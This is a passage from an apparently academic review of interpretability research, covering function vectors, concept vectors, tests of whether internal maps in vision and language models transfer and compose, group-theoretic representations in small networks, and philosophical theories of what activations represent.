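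A function vector might work simply by raising the scores of a fixed set of words. Suppose the model's scores after "France" are 4 for "wine", 3 for "Paris" and 1 for "Rome", and after "Italy" they are 4 for "pasta", 3 for "Rome" and 1 for "Paris". Adding 2 to every capital makes "Paris" the top-scoring word after "France" and "Rome" the top-scoring word after "Italy". The vector would favor capitals in general, and the country in the prompt would determine which capital scores highest.

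Todd and colleagues tested this by constructing vectors that matched only the 100 words each function vector favoured most. For capitals, accuracy in GPT-J fell from 83% to 58%, so favouring capitals may explain much of the effect. For antonyms, it fell from 48% to 5%. The explanation works less well for antonyms because the same words serve as questions and answers, so favouring them all doesn't select the right one. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) supports this distinction with the logit lens, which reads an activation as if it came from the last layer. For antonyms in a base version of Mistral, steering with a function vector scored 0.88, while the logit lens scored 0.18.

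Other recent work confirms some of the original findings and limits others. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that task vectors and function vectors carry similar information, but both tend to work only at key tokens, such as the colon before an answer. Function vectors did not yet work on questions without examples in Gemma 3 models, possibly because of how those models normalise their activations. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) constructs function vectors differently, from the difference between a head's average output on a task and its expected output on general text, which also makes a function vector a kind of displacement by context.

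### The same task in another language or format

If a function vector represents the concept "antonym", it should be the same whether the examples are in English or French. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, write this condition as f(t(x)) = f(x), where t changes the language or format of a prompt x but preserves its concept. They tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on translation, antonyms and categories such as "table → furniture". Function vectors for the same concept were similar across languages, but those from multiple-choice prompts formed a separate cluster regardless of concept.

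They then looked for heads that satisfied the condition better. For each head, they calculated the similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts and checked whether the outputs were more similar when the prompts shared a concept. They added up the outputs of the three best heads to get a concept vector. Concept vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

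The method found no common vector for "next" or "previous". No head's concept score exceeded 0.16 for either, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for the verbal concepts. Yet the larger model answered 98% of questions about neighbouring days, months, letters and numbers correctly. On puzzles that used the alphabet in its normal order, its accuracy was 35%, and it fell to 0 when the researchers shuffled the alphabet enough. "Next" may therefore be several operations in this model, one for each familiar list. But the method tests for a common direction, so it can't rule out a common operation that the model represents in another way.

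*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) is a larger study, covering seven concepts, three formats and four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice formats. The heads behind function vectors also differed from those behind concept vectors, with no overlap among the top five in any model and at most four shared among the top 20.

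To compare the vectors' effects, the researchers mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French and steered the model toward antonyms. Before steering, Llama 3.1 70B answered the question "salty" with the French translation with a probability of 49% and with "sweet" with a probability of 2%. The table lists the token whose probability rose most, in percentage points, after they added each vector.

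| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French examples | the French fragment "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice examples | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Concept vectors are more consistent in similarity tests partly because the researchers chose the attention heads for that consistency. The steering results are more independent evidence, although the researchers report the best settings for each model. Concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the concept, so they can strengthen a task that is already present but can't start one.

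These findings complicate the region account because the location that best represents "antonym" across formats is not the one that makes the model produce antonyms. The differences between function vectors are less surprising on the operation account, because answering "cold" and choosing option (d) are different operations on the model's output. But saying that both express the same concept requires a broader equivalence relation than producing the same next token.

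### An operation stored as a location

A function vector is a list of numbers at a particular site in the model, and adding it to the activations makes the model carry out an operation. A defender of the location account can therefore cite function vectors as support. One can always construct a space whose points represent operations, and function vectors are evidence that language models have something like one. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B from different examples. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks, so "antonym" has a region, just as "cat" does. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt, which would make it more like a condensed example than a stored procedure.

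Todd and colleagues give the opposite reading, that a function vector triggers a procedure in the model rather than performing the task directly. They compare it to a reference to a function in a computer program, which the program can use to call the function but which doesn't contain the function's instructions. The effect fell sharply when they added the vector in late layers, and they inferred that it normally triggers nonlinear computation in those layers.

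For example, suppose a network stores the light switch's state as x, with +1 for on and −1 for off. It stores a command as a pair (a, b) at another site and computes the new state as ax + b. The pair (−1, 0) means "toggle" and (0, 1) means "set on". Copying (−1, 0) into another run would toggle the switch there, so the pair works like a function vector. In a second network that computes −ax + b, the same pair would leave the switch unchanged.

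The strength of this argument for real models depends on how much the later layers contribute. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) trained task vectors directly, which gave higher accuracy than extracting them. It found that their effects pass through the model largely linearly, with rotation in earlier layers and stretching in later ones. This weakens the inference that late layers respond to the vector mainly through nonlinear computation. But if the vector changed the final scores in the same way for every question, it could only favour the same words each time. That might be enough for capitals, but not for antonyms in general, so for some tasks the later layers must combine the vector with the question.

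The evidence suggests that a location in activation space carries at least part of the computation, because researchers can copy a vector from one prompt to another and the model then performs the first prompt's task on the second. But the evidence favours operations as the test of whether two vectors represent the same task. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed only if inserting it gives about the same performance as the examples do and better performance than the question alone. This standard depends on the vector's effect rather than its position. The antonym vectors that Opiełka and colleagues found are nearly perpendicular, so a researcher can recognise both as antonym vectors only from the prompts that produced them or from their effects on the model's answers.

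## Whether internal operations transfer and compose

Relation decoders and function vectors work on new inputs, but researchers have mostly tested them one step at a time. If a network has a reusable operation for "fill the container with red", the operation should also work on a container that wasn't used to find it. Applying the operation for "fill the container with blue" afterwards should produce the same activation as giving the network both instructions. These are much stricter requirements than being able to read the container's colour from an activation.

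### Reading and transforming

Suppose the state of the world is a pair of numbers (u, v), and an encoder keeps only u. A probe can read u perfectly, but no map on the activations can swap u and v, because the states (3, 7) and (3, 2) both have activation 3 but should have activations 7 and 2 after the swap. Yuan Sun uses this example in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* to distinguish reading an attribute from carrying out a change.

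The general condition is short. Let ψ(s) be the activation for state s, and let τ be a change in the world. A matching operation on activations exists exactly when

ψ(s₁) = ψ(s₂) implies ψ(τs₁) = ψ(τs₂).

States that the encoder ψ merges must stay merged after the change τ. The operation is then the map that takes each ψ(s) to ψ(τs). Composition needs no further condition, because doing τ₁ and then τ₂ takes ψ(s) to ψ(τ₁s) and then to ψ(τ₂τ₁s). Sun calls this a matter of definition. The Myhill–Nerode theorem relies on the same idea, since equivalent histories stay equivalent after the same next symbol.

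Losing information isn't always a problem. For the encoder that keeps only u:

| Change in the world | Matching operation on u |
|---|---|
| (u, v) → (2u, v) | u → 2u |
| (u, v) → (u, u + v) | u → u |
| (u, v) → (u + v, v) | none, because the new u depends on v |
| (u, v) → (v, u) | none, because the new u is v |

A change causes errors only when it brings discarded information back into what the encoder keeps, and the size of the error depends on how much it brings back. If the encoder keeps u and discards v, and the two are independent with mean zero and equal variance, the best guess for the new u after a swap is always 0. The typical error of that guess is about 71% of the error from leaving the activation alone. If the new u is 2u + 0.1v, guessing 2u reduces that figure to about 10%. Sun proves a formula for these errors in linear encoders. In trained linear networks, the formula's measure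 of returning information predicted success much better than the number of dimensions the encoder kept (correlations of −0.97 and 0.50). But the formula assumes that inputs vary equally in every direction, and it greatly underestimated the errors in real vision networks.

Even when a matching operation exists, it may not be simple. If v always equals u² at the start, then u → u² exactly reproduces the result of a single swap, but no affine map does. So an affine map can fail either because the encoder lost information or because the right map isn't affine. An encoder that gives every state the same activation satisfies the condition trivially, and every operation becomes "leave".

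In a wide network, two different inputs rarely produce exactly the same activation, so a practical test needs a tolerance. Sun took the 1% of image pairs with the closest outputs in four vision networks. After the same change of hue in both images, 25–46% of these pairs still had outputs that close, compared with 58–82% after blurring. Both results are far above the 1% expected by chance, but the hue change moved many pairs outside the tolerance.

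### Rotating a hue

Hue suits a closer test because it runs around a colour wheel. Sun rendered six shapes in 72 hues, 5 degrees apart, and recorded the activations in trained vision networks. As the hue θ goes around the wheel, a shape's activation traces a closed loop, which one can write as a sum of waves:

h(θ) = c + a₁ cos θ + b₁ sin θ + a₂ cos 2θ + b₂ sin 2θ + …

Here c and the a's and b's are fixed vectors. The terms in θ are the first harmonic, which goes around once for each turn of the wheel, and the terms in 2θ are the second, which goes around twice. If the loop had only these two harmonics, a 90-degree change of hue would rotate the first by a quarter turn and the second by a half turn. The second harmonic alone can't distinguish opposite hues, because a 180-degree change takes it through a full turn.

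In the small object detector YOLO11n, the first two harmonics accounted for 84–88% of the energy (squared distance from the centre) of each shape's loop. The loops for different shapes also turned in nearly the same planes (cosine of at least 0.96). One pair of rotations could therefore approximate a change of hue for all six shapes, even though their loops differ in size. These figures come from one site in one network, and the first two harmonics accounted for less of the energy in the last layers of larger networks (65% in ResNet-50, 60% in ViT-B/16 and 50% in DINOv2-B/14).

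Training did not create this pattern. At the same site, the share was 97.6% in an untrained copy of the detector and 86.8% in the trained one, and the average colour of the pixels alone gave 95%. The loop mostly reflects the input, like the circle of months from word counts, so finding it is not evidence that a network has learned an operation on hue.

Sun tested whether maps could move activations around the hue loop. Starting from a fixed hue, a family of maps with three or four harmonics predicted the activations for other hues with a relative error of 0.17–0.40%, which was 7 to 17 times smaller than the error from leaving the activation unchanged. From starting states left out of the fitting, the best global maps, which use one rule for the whole wheel, did worse at five sites than leaving the activation unchanged. Sun then divided the wheel into 40-degree segments, read the current hue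 from the activation and applied a map fitted to that segment. This did 1.6 to 16 times better than leaving the activation unchanged, and a full trip around the wheel ended within 0.4% of its starting point, even for new shapes.

The local method is still an operation, because a map can use different formulas in different places. But it uses the activation's location to choose the formula. If it had a separate segment for every hue, it would be a lookup table from locations to locations, and couldn't predict anything about a hue missing from the table. Nine segments that also work for new shapes predict more than a table does, but less than a single rotation would.

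### Steps that add up

Sun also split one change into several steps and applied each step's map in turn to the activation in an early layer of a small image classifier. The score compares the resulting output with the classifier's output when the image itself is changed. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the result is no better than leaving the activation alone.

| Total change | Maps applied | Score |
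|---|---|---|
| Hue by 90° | one map fitted to 90° | 0.51 |
| Hue by 90° | 45°, twice | 0.47 |
| Hue by 90° | 22.5°, four times | 0.45 |
| Hue by 90° | 22.5°, only once | 0.21 |
| Blur | one map fitted to the whole blur | 0.76 |
| Blur | half the blur, twice | 0.68 |
| Blur | an eighth of the blur, eight times | 0.48 |
| Blur | an eighth of the blur, only once | 0.60 |

The hue maps compose fairly well. Four small steps do almost as well as one large step, though the large step removes only about half of the error. The blur maps compose badly. Eight steps score lower than the first step alone, partly because a little blur already has much of the full effect on the output.

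Maps can agree with one another and still be wrong. If the maps for 45 and 90 degrees both left the activation unchanged, applying the first twice would give the same result as applying the second, but neither would change the colour. In Sun's experiments, the maps that agreed best with one another were the worst at producing the right activation.

Geometric scores can mislead in a similar way. Across 42 combinations of site and transformation, a random rotation of activation space had the best projection score in 15, ahead of the fitted maps. Yet its effect on the network's output was worse than making no change in all 42. This can happen when a score measures how much of the true displacement a map covers. Suppose an activation should move from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). A random rotation that sends it to (0, 0, 1) covers half of the displacement by leaving the starting point, but ends up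 no closer to the target. A map that sends it to (0.6, 0.4, 0) covers only 40% but ends up much closer.

For photographs, the output score of a single linear map fell with depth in all four networks, for both hue and blur. In ResNet-50, the score for hue dropped from 0.60 in the first measured layer to 0.10 in the last. More complicated maps might still work in deep layers, so Sun doesn't conclude that those layers have fewer operations.

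### Filling and emptying containers

Yang (2026), in *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, looked for reusable operations in the language model Qwen3-4B. The prompts describe containers that are empty or hold red, blue, green or yellow. Five actions either empty a container or fill it with one of the colours. For each action, Yang fitted an affine map A from the activation before the action, h, to the activation after it, h′, both taken at the last token of the prompt. The error is

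|A(h) − h′| / |h′ − h|.

If h is (0, 0) and h′ is (4, 3), the true displacement has length 5, so the prediction (4, 0) has an error of 3/5, or 0.6. Predicting no change always gives an error of 1. The error covers the whole activation, so a prediction can have a large error even if a probe would decode the right colour from it.

Yang fitted the maps on four containers, used a fifth to choose settings and tested them on two more. The following errors are averages over the five actions and three sets of prompts, at layer 28 of 36:

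| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Add the average displacement | 0.917 |
| Affine map fitted to other containers | 0.519 |
| Kernel regression, a more flexible method | 0.520 |
| Affine map fitted to other examples with the test containers | 0.398 |

An affine map is clearly better than a fixed vector, and more flexibility didn't help. The gap between 0.519 and 0.398 means that part of what the map learns doesn't carry over to new containers or contexts. The gap doesn't show that each container has its own operation, because it was smaller (0.473 and 0.424) when Yang divided the containers in seven other ways, and maps for the same action in different containers were slightly more alike than maps for different actions in the same container.

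Yang decided in advance that an error below 0.50 would count as success, and only 4 of the 15 combinations of action and prompt set succeeded. With the fifth container added to the fitting data, the mean error fell to 0.474 and 14 combinations succeeded. The success count for single actions is therefore sensitive to the fitting data, and the sizes of the errors are more informative.

The maps did much worse when applied in sequence. To predict the activation after "fill with red" and then "fill with blue", Yang applied the map for red and then applied the map for blue to the result. Averaged over pairs of different actions, the error was 0.811, compared with 0.443 for a single map fitted directly to each pair. A single affine map can therefore describe the combined change much better than the two separate maps do. Two refits with the extra container lowered the error only to 0.798 and 0.787,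 and neither passed the composition test in any of the three prompt sets.

This failure can show only a limited amount about the operation account because none of the five actions is like "toggle". Filling and emptying are like "set on" for the light switch, so the final state is enough to describe their effect on the container. The second action also overwrites the first, and applying only the second map gave a lower error (0.685) than applying both maps.

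The maps passed a weaker test of composition. For all ten pairs of actions, composing them in the right order gave a lower average error than composing them in reverse order. The average difference was only 0.09, so the maps carry some information about order, but they still miss the endpoint by a wide margin.

Yang then compared layers, and also replaced activations with those for a different container state to see whether the model's answer changed. The effect below is how far the replacement shifted the model's output scores toward the new state's answer, minus the shift from a control replacement.

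| Layer | Error for one action | Error for two composed maps | Effect of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.299 | 0.542 | 0.000 |
| 16 | 0.347 | 0.726 | 0.002 |
| 28 | 0.519 | 0.811 | 2.1 to 2.5 |
| 36 | 0.549 | not tested | 4.3 to 4.6 |

The maps fit best in the layers where replacing the activation had no detectable effect on the answer. The maps may not be tracking the container in those layers. When the last colour mentioned was not the container's current state, a probe at layer 4 identified the correct state, out of five possible states, in only 24–27% of cases. At layer 28, the model does use information about the state, and a probe reads it with 83% accuracy, but the maps don't compose.

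One explanation is that the model never applies these maps, because it can still attend to the earlier tokens when it reads the second action. Yang notes that a reusable operation might still exist in other tokens, combinations of layers, or the stored keys and values. The model may also be unreliable at the task. In prompts designed for a later test of inverse actions, its answers reflected the intended sequence of actions only 49% of the time, and Yang abandoned that test.

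### A control with a known answer

A failed test is informative only if the same test would succeed when an operation exists. Yang therefore constructed artificial activations from the 120 orderings of five items, with ten operations that each swap two items. Each activation contained a table of ones and zeros for the ordering and seven numbers for the context, mixed by a rotation into 64 dimensions. The swaps are exactly linear in this code. Maps fitted to 80 orderings predicted the results of one swap, two swaps, and a swap followed by its inverse for the other 40, with errors below one part in ten million.

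Yang then distorted the code. A smooth curvature shared by all the activations raised the errors to only about 0.01, even at its strongest. Rotating the coordinates of only the held-out orderings raised the errors to 0.81 for one swap and 1.05 for two, although a decoder still identified every ordering. In this second case the operation still exists for every ordering, but a map fitted in the original coordinates fails in the rotated ones, much as a direction fails when copied into another network.

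The control therefore shows that the procedure does not always fail, but a failure could still occur either because the operation is missing or because it uses different coordinates in the new cases. The strongest distortions made the test fail in 23 of 30 runs, one short of the 24 that Yang had required in advance, so the test's ability to detect a distorted operation is also uncertain.

### Two small worlds

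Yang also trained transformers from scratch on two artificial worlds. One has the same 120 orderings and ten swaps. The other is an 11-by-11 grid that wraps around at the edges, with ten operations such as shifting, exchanging the two coordinates and reversing their signs. The networks received a starting state and up to six operations, and had to output the final state.

All six of the larger networks trained on orderings learned the task well enough to be included in the test, and their activations preserved similar arrangements of states after zero, one and two swaps. But affine maps fitted to some starting orderings didn't transfer to others. The normalised error for one swap was about 1.0 to 1.1, roughly the error from always guessing the average activation. In a further analysis of the trained networks, the error was 0.26 for orderings used in the fitting and 0.79 for the rest.

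The grid networks are weaker evidence about operations. The larger ones were more than 99% accurate on sequences of up to six operations but only about 7% on sequences of seven to twelve, so they had not learned a rule they could keep applying. Yang therefore does not use them to decide whether capable networks have reusable maps.

These results do show that relative tests can be misleading. In this grid, 21 of the 45 pairs of operations give the same result in either order. The fitted maps distinguished these pairs from the other 24 perfectly in all nine networks, even though the maps were inaccurate. One network also had very low errors before training, 0.09 for one operation and 0.12 for two, because its activations for different states were nearly the same. This was close to the trivial case in which an encoder merges all states. As training separated the states, the errors rose to 0.81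 and 0.92. A composition score therefore needs a check that the network's activations distinguish the states.

### What two preprints can support

Sun's and Yang's studies are both recent single-author preprints. That matters less for the mathematics, because the argument about swapping u and v holds for any encoder. A single careful experiment can also be enough to show that one property can be present without another. Yang found a layer where the container's state can be decoded with a probe and interventions on it change the answer, but affine maps don't compose. If that result is right, being able to decode a state and show its causal use doesn't guarantee that affine maps compose at the same site.

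Neither study can establish that language models in general lack reusable operations. Yang fixed the main criteria in advance and marks the later refits as exploratory, which makes the results easier to trust. But Yang tested all three sets of prompts on one checkpoint of one model, so they show how much the results vary between prompts but not between models. Sun studied only vision networks, and several of the measurements use a single random seed.

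### Group operations in small networks

Small networks can learn operations that combine correctly, and the standard example is modular addition. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings, including work by Nanda and colleagues, that networks trained on this task consistently learn sine and cosine waves. An intervention by Prieto and colleagues showed that a network can depend on these waves.

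The waves turn addition into a product. Each hidden unit in He and colleagues' network adds a wave for the first number, a, to a wave for the second, b, and squares the sum. Squaring produces the term

2 cos(ωa + φ) cos(ωb + ψ) = cos(ω(a + b) + φ + ψ) + cos(ω(a − b) + φ − ψ),

where ω is the unit's frequency and φ and ψ are the starting points of its waves. The first part on the right depends only on a + b. The unit's output weight for a possible answer c is a third wave, cos(ωc + φ + ψ). With many units whose starting points are spread evenly, most of the unwanted terms cancel, and the score for c is roughly proportional to cos(ω(a + b − c)). This is highest when c is the correct sum.

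If the days of the week are numbered from 0 for Monday, "three days after Saturday" is 5 + 3 = 8, which wraps around to day 1, Tuesday. With ω = 2π/7, the score is 1 for Tuesday and about 0.62 for Monday. Adding the scores at 2ω and 3ω gives totals of 3 for Tuesday and −0.5 for Monday, so several frequencies separate the right answer from its neighbours much more clearly than one.

He and colleagues prove a more general result for two-layer networks that learn to combine the elements of any finite group. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements, and it is irreducible if it cannot be broken down into smaller representations. Under an idealised form of training from random weights, each hidden unit almost certainly settles on one irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. In modular addition, these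 representations are the rotations at each frequency, while in groups where the order of combination matters, they include larger matrices.

This is good evidence that ordinary training can favour the structure of an operation without anyone building it in. It is not evidence of transfer, because the theorem assumes training on every pair of elements. It also doesn't favour operations over locations. The network receives each element as an input and gives it a set of coordinates, so each element is both an operation of the group and a place in activation space.

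The same kind of network can also be described in more than one way. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) reports that Stander and colleagues explained a solution with cosets instead of irreducible representations, which describe group elements as matrices. A coset is a class of elements that differ only by members of a chosen subgroup. For addition modulo 6, for example, the subgroup {0, 2, 4} has two cosets, the even numbers and the odd numbers. Wu and colleagues later brought the two descriptions into a single framework, so they can be compatible. *Sequential Group Composition* itself extends the theory from pairs to longer sequences, for two-layer networks that start with very small weights.

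Transformers can also track permutations, the reorderings that Yang used. Yang cites a 2025 study by Belinda Li, Guo and Andreas, which found two kinds of mechanism in transformers trained on sequences of permutations. Both rely on associativity, meaning that grouping doesn't affect the result, and one also uses parity, whether a permutation amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. Associativity lets a network combine neighbouring permutations first and then combine the results, instead of updating a single state after every step. Such a network would have composable operations, but an affine map from one final-token activation to the next might not capture them, so the study is compatible with Yang's negative result on orderings.

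Researchers can instead build the operation into the model. Chung and colleagues' grid model adds the angles for an action to the angles for a state. They trained it with one penalty when the sum missed the next state and another when an action and its inverse failed to cancel. Over 100 consecutive moves, its accuracy still fell to 1.8%, or to 38.6% with regular correction to the nearest known state.

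Sun did something similar for hue by training a small encoder to turn a vision network's activations into six numbers, four of which rotate by fixed amounts when the hue changes. For new shapes, the encoder recovered the hue with a median error of 3.4 degrees. When Sun trained a linear map instead of fixing the rotation, the map's error was 9.8 degrees on a hue change not used in training, and applying two steps in a row gave a result 9.7 degrees away from the equivalent single step. The fixed rotations compose exactly, but they act on the encoder's six numbers, not on the network's own activations.

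## What makes a region or an operation represent something

In an image classifier, photographs of dogs may reliably produce activations in a particular region of activation space. That region could represent dogs, pictures of dogs, or furry shapes with muzzles, because everything the network receives is a picture and most furry shapes with muzzles in its training data are dogs. Drawing the boundary more exactly would not settle the matter, since all these descriptions can fit the same boundary. Operations have the same problem. The map that a language model applies after "the dog left the room" could represent a dog's leaving, or only a change in which words are likely to come next. What a region or an operation represents must therefore depend on something besides the region's shape or the map's formula.

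### Resemblance, causes and roles

According to structural theories of content, a set of states represents whatever has the same pattern of relations, as a street map represents a town. These theories suit regions of activation space, because distances between regions can match similarities between things. But a pattern usually matches more things than the states represent. Seven points on a circle, for example, match the days of the week and the notes of a seven-note musical scale equally well.

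According to causal theories, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. These theories can distinguish the days from the notes, because the word "Monday" produces one of the points and the note C does not. They have more trouble distinguishing dogs from pictures of dogs, because when a photographed dog causes an activation, the photograph is also a cause, and a nearer one.

Conceptual role theories identify a state's content with its part in the system's reasoning and behaviour, and inferential role theories consider only the reasoning. "Dog" means what it does partly because "Rex is an animal" follows from "Rex is a dog". An inference leads from one state to another, so these theories seem to suit operations. However, each theory can apply to both accounts:

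| Theory of content | A region represents something because | An operation represents something because |
|---|---|---|
| structural resemblance | its distances from other regions match similarities in the world | it combines with other operations as changes in the world combine |
| causal covariation | dogs reliably produce activations there | flipping the switch reliably makes the network apply it |
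| conceptual or inferential role | later layers use activations there in a particular way | it leads from a premise to what follows from it |

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) defend a role theory for language models. They distinguish descriptive semantics, which assigns meanings to sentences, from foundational semantics, which explains what meaning is. They take their foundational semantics from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who bases meaning on the norms that govern inference among language users. They reject truth-conditional semantics for language models partly because it would make the models' output meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. This is a weak reason, since whether the output has meaning is part of the dispute.

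Brandom's theory also gives little support to the operation account. His inferences are moves between sentences in a community of speakers, whereas a network's operations are maps between activations. A speaker can be entitled to infer that Rex is an animal regardless of what happens in the speaker's brain. Arai and Tsugawa value the theory because it explains meaning without internal representations of the world. For the same reason, it gives no grounds for preferring maps to regions as vehicles of meaning.

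### A fox in the dog region

Suppose a fox at dusk produces an activation in the dog region. If the region represents dogs, the activation misrepresents the fox. But if foxes at dusk reliably have this effect, the region covaries with "dog, or fox at dusk", and under a simple causal theory the activation is correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. To solve it, a theory needs some standard of correctness other than what actually causes the activation.

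With operations, a wrong result and a wrong operation can come apart. In the light-switch network, +1 means on and −1 means off:

| Switch before "toggle" | Network's state before | Map the network applies | Network's state after | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | −1 | set on | +1 | wrong | right |
| on | +1 | set on | +1 | wrong | wrong |
| on | −1 | toggle | +1 | right | wrong |

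In the last row, the network starts with a false state and updates it correctly, while in the first row it applies the wrong map and happens to reach the correct state. A single test from one starting state therefore can't show whether the network got the operation wrong.

The condition for matching operations gives a more exact definition of a mistake. Let F be the network's map, τ the change in the world that F is supposed to track, and ψ(s) the activation that correctly represents the state s of the world. F makes a mistake at s if F(ψ(s)) differs from ψ(τs). This definition works only if something has already determined which change F is supposed to track.

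Suppose a network's map for "three days later" is right for every day except Sunday, which it sends to Thursday instead of Wednesday. We could describe the map as "three days later" with one mistake, or as a correct version of "three days later, except four days later from Sunday". Grouping maps by their actual effects favours the second description, under which there is no mistake. Saul Kripke raised a similar puzzle about people in 1982, when he pointed out that a finite record of someone's sums fits addition but also fits infinitely many other rules.

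Training can supply a standard. If it penalised the answer "Thursday", then "Thursday" is a mistake by that standard. For chatbots, Arai and Tsugawa appeal to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and further training favours the kinds of answer they prefer. They develop a consensus theory of truth from such interactions. The rankings come from outside the network, but if the raters share a false belief, that belief will be correct by a standard based on their agreement. And because the raters judge whole answers, their rankings don't directly determine what any one internal map should do.

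### Holism and coarser classes

If a concept's content is its entire role, a change to one inference changes every concept. Learning that basenjis rarely bark slightly changes the role of "dog", which changes the role of "bark" and then of everything connected to it. On this view, nobody could change their mind about dogs, because the new belief would involve a new concept. In a network, a single training step adjusts many weights, so nearly every map changes a little. Fodor and Lepore's objection about shared dimensions raises a similar difficulty for locations.

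The usual reply is to ignore some of the differences between maps. Suppose a training step lowers the probability of "barked" after "The dog" from 0.41 to 0.40, but "barked" remains the most probable word. If we group maps by the word they predict, the old and new maps belong to the same equivalence class, so the content stays the same.

Someone still has to justify which differences to ignore. A traditional proposal is to keep the connections that belong to a concept, such as the one between "bachelor" and "unmarried", and ignore contingent facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use this distinction but set aside the dispute about whether it is sharp. On their account, a transformer stores both kinds of connection mainly in the weights of its multi-layer perceptrons, the parts that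 process each token separately. If so, the storage mechanism itself doesn't separate the two kinds.

Coarse classes can also fail when operations follow one another. Suppose that any state above 0 counts as "on", and that two maps lead to 0.1 and 0.9, so they count as the same. If the next operation subtracts 0.5, the results are −0.4 and 0.4, and only the second is still "on". For a grouping to hold across successive operations, it has to keep every difference that can affect a later outcome of interest, and the more outcomes it includes, the closer it comes to holism again. The reply works best where a network discards the difference, for instance by sending both 0.1 and 0.9 to exactly 1 before the next step.

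### Li's causal quotient

In February 2026, Li proposed that two observations have the same meaning if and only if an agent with limited memory, computing power and bandwidth cannot tell them apart causally. Li formalises causes with Judea Pearl's do-calculus, which distinguishes the effects of an intervention from correlations. A map π assigns each observation a meaning, and the observations that share a meaning form an equivalence class, called a "fibre".

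On one version of this proposal, x and x′ have the same meaning if, for every action the agent can take, each outcome it can register is equally probable after x and after x′. An agent that only receives still images can't distinguish a dog from a good photograph of one. If the agent can also whistle, it can tell them apart, because only the dog might turn its head in response. Whether a dog and a picture of a dog have the same meaning therefore depends on what the agent can do.

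This standard also handles mistakes better than simple covariation does. The fox at dusk lands in the dog region, but foxes and dogs behave differently when somebody calls them, so they belong to different causal classes even if the network groups them together. The standard can't separate two things if no available action would reveal a difference between them. An agent that could never distinguish foxes from dogs would therefore make no mistake by treating them alike.

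Li's definition needs some tightening. For an agent with limited resolution, "cannot tell apart" is not transitive, just as closeness is not. Requiring equal probabilities avoids this problem, but then the outcomes need a definition. If they are raw observations, almost no two situations will match exactly. If they are already grouped by meaning, the definition presupposes part of what it should explain. The Myhill–Nerode theorem avoids this circularity by starting with a fixed set of outcomes, and Li's definition would need something similar.

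Li argues that an agent has to group observations because raw ones almost never repeat. If N observations are equally likely, the chance of seeing any of them twice in T attempts is about 1 − exp(−T²/2N). For a billion attempts and 10³⁰ possible observations, that is about one in two trillion. Without repetition, an agent can't count how often an action leads to an outcome. This is a good argument for some form of generalisation, but not for causal classes in particular, because a network can also learn from observations that are merely close to one another.

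As Li points out, many training methods prescribe in advance what counts as the same. In contrastive learning, for example, training pushes a network to give a picture and an altered copy the same activation. The researchers' choice of alterations, such as cropping or recolouring, then determines what is grouped together, whereas in Li's definition intervention determines this.

Li's thermodynamic argument is much weaker than the definition. Li starts from Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit releases at least k_B·T·ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Li then argues for a limit on how complex a single change of meaning can be, and concludes that bounded agents must develop discrete symbols that they can combine, as in language. Li claims a proof in the abstract, but introduces the limit as a postulate and supports the step to symbols only informally.

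The limit is also too loose to usefully constrain the form of a thought. At body temperature, erasing a bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so the 20 watts that Li associates with a human would be enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Landauer's principle also concerns erased bits, whereas Li limits Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a result. A short program can erase many bits. None of this affects the causal definition, which doesn't involve heat.

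### Directions, links and circuits

Beckmann and Queloz give locations and operations different jobs. They describe three tiers of understanding in language models:

| Tier | What the model connects | Structure in the network |
|---|---|---|
| conceptual | different descriptions of the same thing | a feature, represented as a direction |
| state of the world | separate concepts, as in "Marie Curie was a physicist" | links between features, or features that the model updates as things change |
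| principled | many facts that follow from one rule | a circuit, a group of components that together carry out a computation |

One example of a concept is the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening this direction steers the model's text toward the bridge. The direction also activates on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on images of it, which shows sensitivity. It reaches its highest values only for this bridge, which shows specificity. These tests are good evidence that the direction doesn't represent bridges or famous landmarks in general. They can't show whether it represents the bridge itself or descriptions and pictures of it, because the model receives only descriptions and pictures.

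On this account, a fact is a link between directions. In a simplified example, a layer receives the Golden Gate direction and adds 0.9 times the "San Francisco" direction, 1.0 times "completed in 1937" and 0.8 times "designed by Joseph Strauss". The map from the Golden Gate direction to the "San Francisco" direction, rather than any single direction, represents the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco.

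Circuits can be more general, performing the same operation whatever the tokens mean. An induction head, for example, completes repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text, it predicts "Jordan" after a later "Michael". To make this possible, an attention head in an earlier layer adds information about the previous token to each token's representation. The induction head uses that information to find the token that followed the first "Michael" and copies it. The same circuit works on sequences of random tokens.

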